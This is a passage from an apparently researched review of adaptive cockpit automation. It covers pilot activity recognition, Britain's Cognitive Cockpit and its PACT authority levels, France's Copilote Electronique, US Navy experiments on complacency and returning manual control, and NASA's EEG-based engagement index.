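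A fair test would compare similar crews flying the same missions with adaptive help, with a fixed level of automation, and with no associate. If the group has run such a test, it is most likely reported in "Adaptive or Non-Adaptive?", a 2018 conference paper by Brand and Schulte that appears in the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Publikationen*.

### Knowing what the pilot is doing

The whole chain of decisions depends on recognising the pilot's current activity. If the software fails to recognise that a pilot is already dealing with a problem, it may interrupt him or take over a task he is doing. Later work at Munich showed that this recognition was unreliable. Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2023) explain in *Concept of an Automated Activity Determination* that pilots constantly move their eyes between tasks, and the earlier method turned these glances into a fragmented series of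 activities. They proposed classifying whole sequences of activity instead, using a statistical model called a conditional random field.

They also tried grouping the fragments into longer activities by clustering, which automatically sorts similar data together. *Clustering to Determine Interconnected Activities in Supervisory Control Tasks of Pilots* (Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2023) reports a test with 11 participants in a fast-jet simulator, which compared the groups with the activities that participants reported. They concluded that clustering may not be effective enough for adaptive assistance. These participants were flying a simulated jet and managing several drones, so the problem may have been less severe in the helicopter trial.

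In 2025 the group was still working on recognition. Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte presented an experimental evaluation of an activity recognition system, and Dominik Künzel and Schulte did the same for a system that infers a helicopter pilot's plans and goals. Künzel and other colleagues also proposed a dialogue system for helicopter cockpits based on a large language model. Pilots could use such a system to correct wrong inferences in ordinary speech.

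Other research examines how many drones a pilot can keep track of. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, put five military helicopter pilots in a single-seat attack helicopter simulator. The pilots assigned 44 tasks to drones, whose number gradually increased to seven. Eight times, the pilots received an instruction to look at a particular drone, and the researchers measured how long their eyes took to find it.

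| Drones | Measurements | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 |

Shillig and colleagues' data don't firmly support their conclusion that pilots could track far fewer than the five to seven drones they had expected. Performance dropped when the third drone was added, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and pilots found a drone faster with four than with three. The number of drones also rose as the session went on, so its effect can't be separated from those of practice and fatigue. The eye movements were more informative. Pilots who had lost track of a drone often looked first at a different one, frequently the one they had used most recently. An assistant could treat this mistake as a sign that the pilot needs a reminder of where the drones are.

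The Munich researchers still favour adaptive over adaptable automation. On its research pages, the University of the Bundeswehr Munich calls adapting without human intervention a key function when demands are very high. It also lists as an open question how to teach pilots the way the division of tasks changes.

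## Britain's Cognitive Cockpit and France's Copilote Electronique

British researchers tried to make adaptive automation acceptable by having the pilot agree to each possible change before takeoff. They took this approach after pilots objected to an earlier idea, a "safety net" that would take control from a pilot who could no longer fly.

### A safety net for unconscious pilots

In a hard turn, blood drains from a fighter pilot's head, and the pilot can pass out for 10 to 20 seconds. AGARD's *Safety Network to Detect Performance Degradation and Pilot Incapacitation* (1990), the proceedings of a NATO research symposium, describes a system that would detect the loss of consciousness and override the pilot until he recovered.

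René Amalberti and Jean-Pierre Menu, two French aerospace researchers, said at the symposium that the simplest version would suit only peacetime. It would monitor signals such as G-force, the aircraft's attitude and pressure on the controls, and ask the pilot to confirm that he was conscious. If he did not answer in time, it would level the aircraft. In combat, a jet flying straight and level is an easy target, so a wartime version would have to keep evading the enemy while the pilot was unconscious. They did not expect one before 2005. Handing back control would also be difficult, because pilots usually forget the blackout and carry on from the last situation they remember.

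T. R. Adcock, a Royal Air Force test pilot, told the symposium that most military pilots would react negatively. A false alarm in close formation could cause a collision, and pilots would switch off a system that gave false alarms. Low height and high speed would be useless as triggers in war, when pilots routinely exceed peacetime limits. Pilots also fly the same task in such different ways that he doubted anyone could define degraded performance. But Adcock supported a system that responded only to blackouts from G-force, which had already killed some 10 to 12 military pilots.

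Dennis McBride and two colleagues surveyed 38 US Navy aircrew, none of whom reported ever having blacked out this way. Of the 35 who answered a question about tactics, 18 thought automatic recovery would be a disadvantage and 5 an advantage. Opinions improved as the crew got more control over the system. With an on/off switch, 17 of 35 liked automatic recovery and 9 disliked it. With a switch, a warning and adjustable altitudes for both the warning and the recovery, 24 of 37 liked it and 5 disliked it.

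### Three modules for a fast-jet cockpit

The Cognitive Cockpit was a three-year UK Ministry of Defence project for fast-jet pilots, based at the government's Centre for Human Sciences in Farnborough. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (2002), recall that the need to override the pilot had "proved hard to sell". They wanted a system that could help a struggling pilot, preferably without doing so. It had three modules:

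- **The Situation Assessment Support System** tracked the mission, the aircraft and outside threats, and recommended actions using tactical knowledge collected from experts.
- **The Cognition Monitor** estimated the pilot's state from brain and heart signals, gaze, control movements, the pilot's own workload ratings and the flight conditions. It gave separate estimates for visual load, auditory load, each hand, alertness and so on.
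- **The Tasking Interface Manager** compared the output of the other two modules with the mission plan. It then set the level of automation for each task and decided how prominently to display each message.

The third module built on lessons from the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. The pilot and the software worked from the same model of the mission's tasks, so the pilot could delegate a task much as he would to another crew member.

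### Six levels and a contract

The Cognitive Cockpit's scale for dividing authority between pilot and computer is called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). Its levels differ, for example, in how much authority the computer has over releasing chaff, the metal strips that confuse a missile's radar.

| Level | Name | How chaff release would work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | The pilot decides and releases the chaff without help |
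| 1 | At call | The computer gives advice if the pilot asks for it |
| 2 | Advisory | The computer recommends a release, and the pilot carries it out |
| 3 | In support | The computer recommends a release and carries it out if the pilot authorises it |
| 4 | Direct support | The computer announces a release and carries it out unless the pilot cancels it |
| 5 | Automatic | The computer releases the chaff, and the pilot can interrupt |

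Levels 3 and 4 of PACT correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. PACT has no equivalent of their highest level, at which the computer ignores the human. Its levels 1 to 4 are named after the terms armies use for kinds of support between units, which the designers expected military pilots to understand easily.

Before the flight, the pilot set a default level for each task and could also agree to contingencies, other levels that would apply under stated conditions. Taylor and colleagues call the result a contract. In their example, chaff release starts at level 5 and can drop to 4, 2 or 0, for example when less than 30% of the chaff remains. Levels 1 and 3 are unavailable. The designers expected the pilot to change levels in flight by voice, touch screen or switches on the throttle and stick.

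The contract combines adaptable and adaptive automation. The pilot chooses the rules and can change a level at any time, but the machine applies the rules without further approval, so the pilot doesn't have to choose a mode in the middle of an attack. The contract also gives the pilot more precise control than the list of approved allocations in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, because the pilot can attach conditions to each level.

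### Two missiles on the way home

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the system with a fictional mission. A lone jet has bombed an airfield and is flying home at 450 knots, 100 to 300 feet above the ground, when its radar warning receiver detects an unexpected missile battery. The modules then respond as follows:

1. The situation module recommends jamming the radar, turning across its beam, releasing chaff and launching a decoy.
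2. The task manager checks the contracts. Jamming is at level 3, so it waits for the pilot's approval. The turn is at level 2, so it shows the pilot the manoeuvre but doesn't fly it.
3. The chaff supply is below 30%, so chaff release drops from level 5 to level 4. The pilot hears "About to chaff" and has a few moments to cancel.
4. The chaff system fails, and the pilot looks down to restart it. When a sensor detects an incoming missile, the computer releases flares, which are at level 5.
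5. The chaff still doesn't work. The Cognition Monitor detects that the pilot is looking down at it and isn't attending to the missile, and the task manager repeats a spoken warning until he acknowledges it.
6. The computer starts an evasive manoeuvre, also at level 5. Five seconds before impact, the pilot interrupts with a manoeuvre of his own.

The first missile explodes 200 metres away, but a second explodes closer and causes a fuel leak. The situation module calculates two routes to a diversion airfield and recommends one. The Cognition Monitor then infers from the pilot's stress and fixed gaze that he has less capacity than usual. Jamming and flares rise from level 3 to level 4, so they no longer need his approval. Under the same contract, evasive manoeuvres drop from level 3 to level 2 because fuel is short, which gives the machine less authority over them.

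The example also shows how hard the contracts could be to remember. Flares and evasive manoeuvres are at level 5 for the first missile, but at level 3 in the plan for the same flight home about a minute later. Taylor and colleagues don't explain the difference. A pilot could look up the current levels and the reasons for a change on a screen, but that would take attention when he had little to spare.

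### When the pilot has withheld authority

Suppose the pilot had set evasive manoeuvres to level 2 with no contingency for overload, and was still looking down at the chaff controls with a missile seconds away. The Cognition Monitor might detect the problem, and the task manager, which had five grades of message from "background" to "compelling", could make its warning more insistent. But under the contract, the computer could not fly the manoeuvre, so if the pilot did not react, the missile would probably hit.

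Level 3 would not have saved him either, because in the mission's timeline an offer the pilot doesn't answer counts as rejected. Only level 4 or 5 would have let the computer act.

There is still a good argument for respecting the pilot's refusal. He may have withheld authority because an automatic turn could hit a wingman or ruin an attack, and the software might not account for this. But he may just not have anticipated the situation when he planned the flight. Planners could reduce this risk by asking, for each task the pilot keeps, what the computer should do if he doesn't respond.

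A pilot who agrees to automatic flares when he is overloaded still depends on the Cognition Monitor to detect the overload correctly. A false alarm would waste a few flares, but if the rule covered evasive turns, it could take the aircraft off a bombing run. The reliability of brain, heart and eye signals therefore limits how much authority a pilot can sensibly delegate in advance.

Spatial disorientation is even harder to handle, because the pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. In the most dangerous form, he doesn't know anything is wrong, so his body may show no sign of stress. Taylor and colleagues expected the clearest evidence to come from the aircraft, for example an unplanned loss of height. They proposed prompts such as "Check altitude" and more help from the ground collision system.

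In the form of disorientation that Taylor and colleagues considered most disabling, the pilot knows that he is disoriented but can't overcome it. They write that the computer would then take control until he recovered, but their proposed settings put the automatic recovery at level 4, where the pilot can still cancel it. That would work for an unconscious pilot, who can't cancel it, but a disoriented pilot might cancel a correct recovery because it felt wrong. The computer could rule this out only by ignoring his input, an idea pilots had already resisted.

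### One demonstration at Farnborough

The team demonstrated the system to the Ministry of Defence on 23 March 2001. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a Royal Air Force test pilot, repeatedly flew the missile attacks and the change of route. Aviation Today (2005) describes the cockpit as a simulator based on the F-16.

The demonstration showed that the modules and the contracts could work together on a scripted mission. Taylor and colleagues call it successful, but they give no figures for workload, missile hits or the accuracy of the Cognition Monitor. They designed the mission to be too hard for a pilot without adaptive help, but they report no flight without that help to confirm that it was. They name only one pilot, so his success is weak evidence that others would write sensible contracts or remember them.

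Taylor and colleagues proposed the measures against disorientation, added them to the demonstration's storyboard and worked through them on paper. They wrote that the software needed more expert knowledge before it could choose the right tactics for an incapacitated pilot.

Later work focused on measuring the pilot. Dylan Schmorrow managed a DARPA program on adapting computers to their users' mental state. In Aviation Today's *Q&A Lt. Cmdr. Dylan Schmorrow* (2005), he said that the British company QinetiQ would deliver a full simulator to the United States that summer. Kollmorgen, a manager at the simulation company BMH Associates, described the cockpit as a test bed for physiological sensors and future tactical cockpits.

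### Copilote Electronique

France's defence procurement agency, the DGA, started Copilote Electronique in 1986 to bring expert systems into combat aircraft by about 2010. In 1994 it funded a three-year phase aimed at a version of the Rafale fighter due to enter service in 2004. Thierry Joubert and colleagues describe the plans in the workshop volume edited by Taylor and Reising. The phase's goal was a ground simulation of low-level strike and escort missions, and the software did not have to meet strict real-time limits.

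The team arranged the system as a pyramid, with the sensors and computers at the bottom and the pilot at the top. In between, software modules assessed the situation, managed plans and selected the information that the pilot needed. Five companies shared the work:

| Company | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| SAGEM | The aircraft's own systems |
| Sextant Avionique | Mission conditions and planning |
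| Matra Défense | Air threats and offensive weapons |
| Dassault Electronique | Ground threats and countermeasures |
| Dassault Aviation | The pilot's state and plans, and the interface |

The system was to offer the pilot a few actions, then examine the consequences of the one he chose before carrying it out. The pilot therefore started each handoff, and Joubert and colleagues describe nothing like a contract that would let the system act when he was silent.

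To track intent, the modules needed a common language of plans and goals. The team expected detailed pre-flight plans and procedures to make the pilot's intentions easier to recognise. Dassault exchanged experience with Lockheed's Pilot's Associate team, and the French engineers concluded that expert interviews alone were not enough to build a reliable knowledge base. They planned to test and correct the experts' knowledge in a simulator.

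IMASSA, a French aerospace medicine institute, studied Mirage F1 reconnaissance pilots and wrote rules for the design. One rule was that the system should not look for the best solution if the pilot had no time to understand it. For example, a slightly longer route that the pilot understands at once may be more useful than the best one. The advice also had to suit the individual pilot's skills. For each kind of mission, it had to follow a single expert's way of thinking, so that a change of approach would not surprise the pilot.

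Joubert and colleagues wrote their paper about six months into the new phase, so they could report a design but no trial results. There is little public evidence about what followed. Dassault Aviation lists an "electronic copilot" for two-seat fighters among its 1990s work and data fusion on the Rafale among its 2000s work, but it doesn't say that one led to the other.

It is also unclear whether Copilote Electronique influenced Man-Machine Teaming, a set of studies that the DGA commissioned from Dassault and Thales in 2018. According to Dassault Aviation's *Human-machine interface*, the studies included a virtual assistant and a smart cockpit for future versions of the Rafale and for its successor. Copilote Electronique had similar aims, and Dassault worked on both, so some experience may have carried over, but there is no documented influence.

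## Experiments on loss of awareness and periodic return of manual control

An assistant that takes over a pilot's task may have to give it back, sometimes without warning. From about 1990, the US Navy ran laboratory experiments on how people are affected while automation performs a task for them. Within about 20 minutes, people became poor at noticing that the automation had failed. The experiments also tested a simple remedy, handing the task back for ten minutes while the automation still worked.

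Out-of-the-loop performance loss can have three causes. A pilot who isn't watching the automation won't notice that it has failed. A pilot who is watching may still not understand what the aircraft is doing. A pilot who has noticed and understood may be out of practice at doing the task by hand. Attention can lapse in minutes, while skill fades over months or years, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

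*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes two airline cases. At Detroit in 1987, an airliner took off with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew had relied on a warning system, which failed, instead of monitoring the settings themselves. In the other case, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot lost track of the aircraft's condition. The problem stayed hidden until the autopilot gave out and the jet fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific.

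### The Navy's program

The Navy's Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits program was meant to give designers of tactical cockpits guidelines based on experiments. The Naval Air Warfare Center in Warminster, Pennsylvania, worked on it with the Catholic University of America and the University of Minnesota. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven of the program's papers and thirteen provisional guidelines.

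Much of the work used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a laboratory simulation in which a person does several tasks at once. In the experiments described here, participants did all of the tasks except answering radio calls. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the middle of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges for abnormal engine temperatures and pressures.

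One experiment compared automating a whole task with splitting it between people and the automation. Splitting the gauge task raised workload because people had to decide, for each fault, whether they or the automation should respond.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) found that people did a task about as well after ten minutes of automation as they had before. Of the 24 young adults tested, 18 did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one automated for the next ten, and then took it back, going through this sequence four times. Automating one task helped them with tracking and with the gauges, though practice reduced the benefit.

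### Failing to notice

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examined longer periods of automation in two experiments with 40 people. In the main task set, participants did tracking and fuel management by hand for four 30-minute sessions while the automation monitored the gauges. The 1992 report gives the details for an early group of 24. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation always caught 14 of them for some participants, always caught nine for others, and alternated between the two for the rest. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

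People working with constant automation caught only about 32% of the faults the automation missed, compared with over 75% when they watched the gauges themselves. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Those with alternating automation exceeded 80% after the fourth block. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up with the alternating group.

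People detected the failures very efficiently when the gauges were their only task, so they evidently could do the job but stopped looking when they had other work. Some of this was sensible because the researchers had told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel. But a person whose automation misses seven faults in a block should look more often than one whose automation misses two, yet the two groups did not differ significantly. People seem to have formed a view of the automation early and kept it.

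Experienced pilots did better, but the eight tested still caught only about 55% of the faults the automation missed, compared with about 70% of faults when they watched the gauges themselves. The systems in all these experiments failed far more often than aircraft equipment does, so the exact detection rates don't apply to a cockpit.

Researchers are still distinguishing between the ways monitoring can fail. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) reports that people's eyes move differently when they disengage from a supervisory task than when their vigilance declines.

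### Failing to understand

In a 1995 study, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people solve a navigation problem with an expert system whose share of the decision ranged from none to all, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Full automation mainly reduced participants' comprehension of the situation, not their perception of the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from solving the problem to checking the system's answer.

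Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation. Thirty students removed coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. In some trials the automation stopped at three random times, and the student had to work manually for one minute. In others the screen froze while the student answered questions about the situation. The students completed the most work when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out, and less when the computer also helped to devise strategies.

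Endsley and Kaber (1999) concluded in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that having automation carry out actions in people's place made them recover less well when it failed, even though this arrangement was best for routine work.

Loss of awareness also depends on the kind of task. A warning light always means the same thing, but whether a fuel pump should be open depends on the state of the tanks and the other pumps. A glance at the screen restores less awareness when the meaning of a reading depends on what happened earlier. In the Navy's 1992 study, people supervising automation reported 50% of its deviations in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites a related finding by Navy researchers Carmody and Gluckman that high automation of complex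 tasks caused heavy losses of understanding.

### Which flying skills fade

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews research that found that skills decay without use, and that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014, when 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. A pilot who takes over from the automation may therefore lose track of the aircraft's position even while holding altitude accurately.

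Gan and Gan also describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual precision approach better than total experience or time since flight school did. The study was observational, so the link may exist partly because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often.

US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. These exercise hand control but do little for the ability to navigate without a map, which is the less durable skill. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually.

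Better automation can make the problem worse by weakening the case for practice. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a model of an organisation that checks work for errors. With its best automated checker, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors, but it stops routine practice and so detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, it still detects 75.0% at that point. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements, but an air force deciding how many hours to spend on manual flying has the same incentive to cut practice as automation improves.

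### Ten minutes of manual control

The Navy's best-known experiment tested whether a spell of manual work could restore attention. The final paper is *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), and Morrison's collection contains an early account with the detection rates. Eighteen people who weren't pilots worked for three 30-minute sessions, tracking and managing fuel by hand throughout. Automation watched the gauges and missed some of the faults. The groups differed only in what happened between minutes 40 and 50:

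- In the control group, the automation kept the gauges.
- In the model-based group, everyone took the gauges back, on the assumption that anyone's monitoring would have become poor by then.
- In the performance-based group, people took them back only if their detection rate was below a set level, which another paper in the collection gives as 57%.

After a warning, the automation resumed for the last 40 minutes.

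All three groups caught only about 35% of automation failures in the first 40 minutes. In the ten minutes after the automation resumed, the two groups with a manual period caught about 60%, compared with about 30% in the control group. The advantage then shrank, and Morrison writes that monitoring declined at essentially the same rate as it had at the start. Ten minutes of manual work thus improved monitoring for up to 40 minutes, mostly at the beginning.

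The following table converts the rates into faults missed per hundred.

| Who was watching | Missed per hundred |
|---|---|
| Non-pilots, without automation | 25 |
| Non-pilots, backing up constant automation | 68 |
| Pilots, without automation | 30 |
| Pilots, backing up automation | 45 |
| All three groups, before minute 40 | 65 |
| Control group, minutes 50 to 60 | 70 |
| Groups with a manual period, minutes 50 to 60 | 40 |

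The two triggers worked about equally well, but the experiment was a poor test of the difference between them. With average detection near 35%, most people in the performance-based group would have fallen below 57%, so both groups received nearly the same treatment. In addition to keeping people involved, the manual period may have reminded them what a fault looked like.

Pilots showed a similar gain. In another experiment, non-pilots took back manual control of the gauges twice, half an hour apart, and their monitoring stayed better overall than it had been before the first return. The researchers suggested that designers could set the interval between returns based on the detection rate they needed.

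Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce the effect in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, testing 60 people on the original MATB and a newer version. Most participants resumed manual control of the gauges halfway through, while a control group did not. The return of manual control had no significant effect, but monitoring performance differed significantly between the two versions. This doesn't prove that returning control is useless, but the study was more than three times the size of the 1996 experiment, and it suggests that the layout of the gauges may matter more than the schedule of returns.

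### What the return costs

The rates in the table are calculated over different sets of faults. A person watching the gauges alone can miss any fault, whereas a person backing up the automation can miss only the faults it has already missed. Temporarily returning to manual control therefore makes people better monitors afterward but removes the automation during the manual period.

A rough calculation shows when a temporary return to manual monitoring is worthwhile. It compares 50 minutes of uninterrupted automation with ten minutes of manual monitoring followed by 40 minutes of automation, assuming 16 faults every ten minutes. A person monitoring alone catches 75% of all faults. When the automation is on, the person catches 30% of the faults it misses, or 60% after a period of manual monitoring. The calculation generously assumes that this improvement lasts the full 40 minutes.

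| Faults the automation catches | Missed without a return | Missed with a return |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 16 | 24.5 | 15.2 |
| 14 of 16 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

A temporary return to manual control clearly helps when the automation is poor, makes no real difference with the better system in the Navy's experiments, and does harm when the automation is highly reliable. In the last row, nearly all the missed faults occur during the ten minutes of manual control. The calculation leaves out complete failures of the automation, after which the person must carry on alone. If such a failure would destroy the aircraft, a return to manual control could be worth a few extra missed faults, but designers would have to show that it made people readier for the failure.

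Manual periods also take up attention that other tasks need. In 2004 Kaber and Endsley varied both the level of automation and the share of time it was on. Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) recounts that the level mainly determined performance on the main task, while periods of automation improved performance on a secondary monitoring task. Handing the main task back more often would reduce the improvement in monitoring.

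In another Navy experiment, tracking switched between manual and automatic 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. Preliminary results showed that performance on all three measures worsened with more switches, though the decline seemed smaller when the participant controlled the switching. Researchers can now study both voluntary and forced handoffs with *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*. Display design may also help, since the Navy found that people returned to manual control more easily when they could act directly on the objects shown on the screen.

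### Do people recover worse from more automation?

The argument for keeping people involved assumes that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people lose awareness and cope worse with a failure. Linda Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Researchers call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. A decoy dispenser makes this change when the crew switches it from manual to semi-automatic mode.

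*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the automation moved one of the aircraft itself. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, but they resolved about as many, and their workload was not significantly lower.

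Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the trade-off in more realistic work, with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, but didn't find it. They argued that trained crews can fall back on procedures, colleagues and several sources of information.

Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. In their view, Jamieson and Skraaning chose an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness poorly and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also pointed out that the operators' self-ratings partly matched the lumberjack pattern.

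These objections weaken the nuclear study's case against the trade-off, but they don't show that the trade-off exists in real control rooms. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes even the laboratory results, from the few systematic studies then available, as somewhat mixed. The trade-off seems well supported where one person must notice a silent failure alone, but less so for a trained crew. A single-seat fighter has a trained pilot but no colleague to notice what the pilot has missed, so neither body of evidence fits it exactly.

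Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies found that adaptive automation improved safety-related measures such as failure detection by about 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). The comparison groups included manual control as well as static automation, so the figure doesn't isolate the advantage over a good fixed design. None of the studies measured long-term skill retention, but two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no significant difference from static automation, and the other found a slight decline.

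### Scheduled returns in combat

A fixed schedule that alternated 40 minutes of automation with 10 minutes of manual control would give the pilot the task for a fifth of the flight, so a threat that appeared at a random moment would have a one-in-five chance of falling in a manual period. The pilot could probably ignore the task for a minute if it only involved watching engine gauges. But if the task were releasing decoys, the pilot would have to do it manually as a missile approached, even though the automation is faster.

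Griffiths and colleagues' results suggest that a busy moment is the worst time for a handback. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. An earlier study by the same group found no such effect, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a handback during an attack would add work when the pilot had the least capacity for it.

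Suspending the schedule whenever sensors detect a threat would solve only part of the problem, because the sensors may miss the threat or detect it a few seconds after manual control has returned to the crew. A safer rule would return manual control only during parts of the flight when a missed fault is unlikely to be fatal, such as the transit to and from the target. Attention is also most likely to drift during these periods. The Navy's Parasuraman and colleagues thought boredom was less of a problem in military aircraft than in airliners, except on long transport flights. A tanker or transport crew on an eight-hour leg would therefore gain more from scheduled returns to manual control than a fighter pilot in the middle of an attack.

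One participant in *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a study of a cockpit guidance system based on a large language model, warned that pilots who grew used to the system making decisions might react more slowly. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (2026) considers it an open question when the system should withdraw support so that the operator is still ready to take over. It also argues that measuring an operator's state, for instance from brain signals, doesn't by itself justify changing the automation.

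A simulator or a training flight is the better place to practise skills that fade over months. A pilot can navigate without the map display or fight without the automatic dispenser, and an instructor can stop the exercise if it goes wrong. Watching the engine gauges for ten minutes on the way to a target would not exercise either skill.

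## Brain, heart and eye signals as triggers

The Navy's experiments gave a task back at a fixed time or after a person had already missed too many faults. A trigger based on the body could act sooner, while performance still looks normal. In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and Old Dominion University in Virginia built one that used brain waves to decide when a person should steer by hand. It worked as a closed loop:

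1. Sensors measure a signal, such as brain activity, heart rate or gaze.
2. Software converts the signal into an estimate of the person's state.
3. The software compares the estimate with a threshold.
4. If the estimate has crossed the threshold, a task moves between the person and the machine.
5. The sensors measure again, now with the person doing different work.

Such a loop is hard to design because the pilot's workload, which triggers the automation, changes as soon as the machine takes over. A missile warning, by contrast, does not depend on who releases the decoys.

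### NASA's engagement index

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Software separates the recording into frequency bands and calculates the power in each. NASA's method used theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Earlier research had linked beta to arousal, and high theta and low beta to poor attention. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared several ways of combining the bands and found that this one reflected engagement best:

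engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Later experiments multiplied the result by 20, which gives values between about 2 and 20. The loop gave the MATB's tracking task to the computer when the index was high and returned it to the person when the index was low.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The person's average index before the session was 10, and power is given as a percentage of the total.

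| Reading | Beta | Alpha | Theta | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 22 | 18 | 20 × 24 / 40 = 12 | Above 10, so the computer takes over |
| Later | 18 | 26 | 19 | 20 × 18 / 45 = 8 | Below 10, so the person steers again |

The software averaged the index over the last 20 seconds and updated it every two seconds. Averaging keeps a brief disturbance from reallocating the task, but it also delays the response. If this person's index jumped from 8 to 14 and stayed there, the average would take about eight seconds to pass 10, which may be too long for a pilot under missile attack.

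The first version of the loop automated the task whenever the index was rising and returned it to the person whenever the index was falling. As Prinzel explained in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (1998), this could take the task away from someone whose engagement was rising but still far below normal. Later versions therefore compared the index with the person's own baseline.

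### Running the loop backwards

The rule in the example uses negative feedback, countering high engagement by giving the person less to do. Pope's team also ran the loop with positive feedback, so that people steered when their engagement was high and watched when it was low. They did this to test the index, not to propose it for a cockpit.

If an index measures engagement, and steering raises engagement, then negative feedback should switch the task back and forth often, while positive feedback should keep people in one mode for longer, more irregular periods. If the index is unrelated to engagement, the two kinds of feedback should not differ in this way.

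Pope's study had six participants. In *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, Freeman (1995) repeated it with 36, assigning 12 to each of three formulas. Only the formula with all three bands consistently produced more switches under negative feedback. Average tracking error was also lower under negative feedback, at 11.07 compared with 12.03, but technical problems limited the performance data to 18 people.

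That 8% difference is weak evidence for the loop because the comparison was with positive feedback, which gives people work when they are already highly engaged and leaves them idle when their attention is drifting. A system could outperform positive feedback without being any better than a fixed schedule.

### The same help at other times

Frequent switching might improve performance whatever triggers it. Prinzel cites an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which six pilots tracked better when the task switched between manual and automatic control every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60. A fair test of switching triggered by brain signals therefore needs a control group whose task switches just as often, but independently of them.

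Prinzel did this with 36 students in three groups of 12. In the first group, each student's own EEG controlled the switches in the tracking task. Each student in the second group was "yoked" to a student in the first and got the same schedule of switches. The third group got a similar number of switches at random times. Everyone did two 16-minute trials, one with a negative-feedback schedule and one with a positive-feedback schedule, while counting occasional high tones.

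| What set the switching times | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own EEG | 8.55 | 63.70 |
| A partner's EEG | 11.06 | 88.04 |
| Chance | 10.45 | 88.50 |

The students whose own EEG controlled the task had 18% less tracking error than those with random switching, even though these averages include the trial in which the loop worked against them. They did best under negative feedback. Prinzel also measured the brain's response about 300 milliseconds after each high tone. This response usually shrinks when the main task gets harder, but under negative feedback it was at least twice as large in the EEG group as in any other condition, which suggests that these students had attention to spare. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) reports the same experiment, so the two publications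 count as one result.

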